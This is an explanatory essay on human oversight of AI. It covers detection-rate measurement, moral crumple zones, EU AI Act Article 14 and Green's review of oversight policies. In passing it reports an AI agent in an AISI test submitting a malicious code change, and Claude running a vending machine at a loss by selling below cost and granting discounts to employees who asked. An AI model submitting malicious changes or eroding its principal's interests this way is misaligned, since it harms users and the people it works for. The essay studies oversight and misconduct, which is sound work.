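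Incidents cannot show how often people succeed as the last check. AISI searched all 122 runs of its test, so it can give a rate for misconduct, but it has no rate for how often the people on the other side would catch it. A maintainer who caught only one malicious change in four would still have had a 25 per cent chance of refusing this one.

Collecting more incidents may not help, because some kinds are more likely to become public than others. Suppose reviewers catch 900 of 1,000 malicious changes. Only nine of these catches become public, because routine refusals are rarely reported. Users later discover 20 of the 100 changes that got through. Anyone counting the known cases would find nine catches and 20 failures, and conclude that reviewers catch about 31 per cent of malicious changes instead of 90 per cent. If nobody discovered the changes that got through, they would conclude that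 reviewers never fail. To estimate a detection rate, researchers need a record of every case in which a person could have stopped something harmful, or they need to plant errors themselves.

### The moral crumple zone

After a failure, attention usually turns to whoever made the last decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that this person may have had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human operator in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it.

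One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought it had closed, and made the accident worse. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. In both cases the operators made serious mistakes, but designers and managers had helped create the conditions for them.

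An overseer of AI could be blamed in the same way. If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code, users might have blamed the maintainer for carelessness, although AISI had given the agent its freedom to act. The Israeli army also places the decision with its analysts when it defends the software as merely a tool for them. If the analysts had only twenty seconds for each target, commanders who set that pace would bear much of the responsibility, even though an officer had approved every strike.

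Elish's idea does not excuse every operator. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, that the software had failed to identify the pedestrian correctly, and that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. She had some control, because she could have watched the road, so any injustice lay in holding her alone responsible.

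An organisation can create a moral crumple zone without intending to. A company may add an approval step on a lawyer's advice and expect the clerk to catch mistakes. But if it gives her three hundred payments to approve on a screen that doesn't show account numbers, the main effect of her approval is that she is named in the investigation when a payment goes wrong.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is meant to give overseers the means to do their job. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems or put their names on them, to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The system must enable the overseer to do five things, as far as appropriate and proportionate.

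| Ability that Article 14 requires | How oversight could still fail |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect malfunctions | Nobody tells the overseer which past outputs were wrong |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows about the bias but still accepts bad suggestions |
| Interpret the output correctly | The evidence that would expose the error is in another system |
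| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Her manager discourages her from doing so |
| Interrupt the system and bring it safely to a halt | She learns of the problem too late |

Providers must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the organisation using it to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Under Article 26, the organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

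The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical characteristics. Before an organisation acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately confirm it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The second check adds little if both people compare the same blurred photograph and mistakenly see a match.

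No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in certain products. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The EU's member states gave final approval in June 2026 (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to those that form part of regulated products such as machinery.

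Even then, many agents will fall outside Article 14. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not cover a targeting system like the one Abraham described. Its list of high-risk uses also does not include a general-purpose agent filling in web forms or paying a company's invoices. The accounts clerk would have to rely on her employer to provide a useful screen and a working stop button.

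Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act's approach to oversight suits agents poorly, because it assumes that a system has clear boundaries and fairly stable risks. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine for about a month. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked. Each discount was trivial and the loss came from the pattern, so an overseer had no single disastrous output to override. Article 14 requires overseers to be able to detect unexpected performance, so it could cover such a case, but a provider would have to show them totals and trends as well as individual decisions.

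### Green's review of 41 policies

Laws like this assume that people can oversee an algorithm if they have suitable tools and authority. Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and public policy, examined that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies and found three approaches. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some emphasised that officials must be free to override the machine, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful".

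Green found two flaws in these policies. First, research gave little reason to think that people could do what the policies expected of them. People often could not judge how good an algorithm's predictions were, and their overrides could make decisions less accurate or less fair. Second, the policies made it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency could answer criticism by saying that an official would make the final decision, and the official could then take the blame for a bad one.

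In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consult a commercial score that predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, although the company kept its formula secret. The court added warnings and limits, but it allowed the score partly because judges would not base a sentence on it alone. A judge who cannot examine the formula may find it hard to decide how much weight to give the score.

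Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and could reject it. Existing policies mostly rely on the individual overseer to catch the system's mistakes once it is in use. Green's proposal would shift the burden to the agency, which has the money and authority to run a test.

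Such a test can be small if the standard is modest. Suppose an agency plants errors in its officials' work and they catch the first 14. Officials who caught only 80 per cent of errors would do this about 4 per cent of the time, so the result would be fairly good evidence that they catch more than that. Similar evidence that they catch more than 99 per cent would require them to catch 299 errors in a row. The agency would also have to plant realistic errors, repeat the test when the software changed, and keep staff from being more careful than usual during the test. An agency that badly wanted to use the algorithm might choose errors that were easy to find, which is one reason for outside review.

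This proposal is demanding and could delay useful systems. If an existing paper process makes many mistakes, people suffer from them while an agency gathers its evidence. A fair comparison would therefore include the old process, the algorithm alone, and the algorithm with human review. Green was writing about governments, whose decisions people often cannot escape. The case for requiring the same public procedure is weaker when a private company lets software make routine purchases such as stationery.

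Later experiments, in which people missed planted dangerous commands or followed an agent's arbitrary preferences, support much of Green's evidence about human performance. But laws that require oversight can be valuable even if people catch fewer errors than lawmakers hope. They give someone affected by a decision a person to appeal to, and they make it harder for an organisation to claim that nobody was responsible. A clerk can also more easily resist pressure to approve everything if the law requires her employer to give her authority to override the system.

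Oversight requirements can also improve design. A provider that must let overseers understand and interrupt its system cannot sell one that cannot be interrupted. If regulators took the requirement seriously, they could object to a screen that omits information an overseer needs. Article 14 also avoids part of the problem Elish identified, because its legal duties fall on providers and the organisations that use their systems, not on the individual overseer. Employers may still blame her, and other laws may hold her liable, but the company cannot meet its duties under the Act merely by appointing her.

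Article 14's remaining weakness is that it does not itself require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. A provider could supply a stop button, a training course and a warning about automation bias without finding out whether they make any difference. Regulators could close much of this gap by asking providers to show, with results from tests that use planted errors, that people can "effectively" oversee a system. Providers have until at least December 2027 to produce those results.
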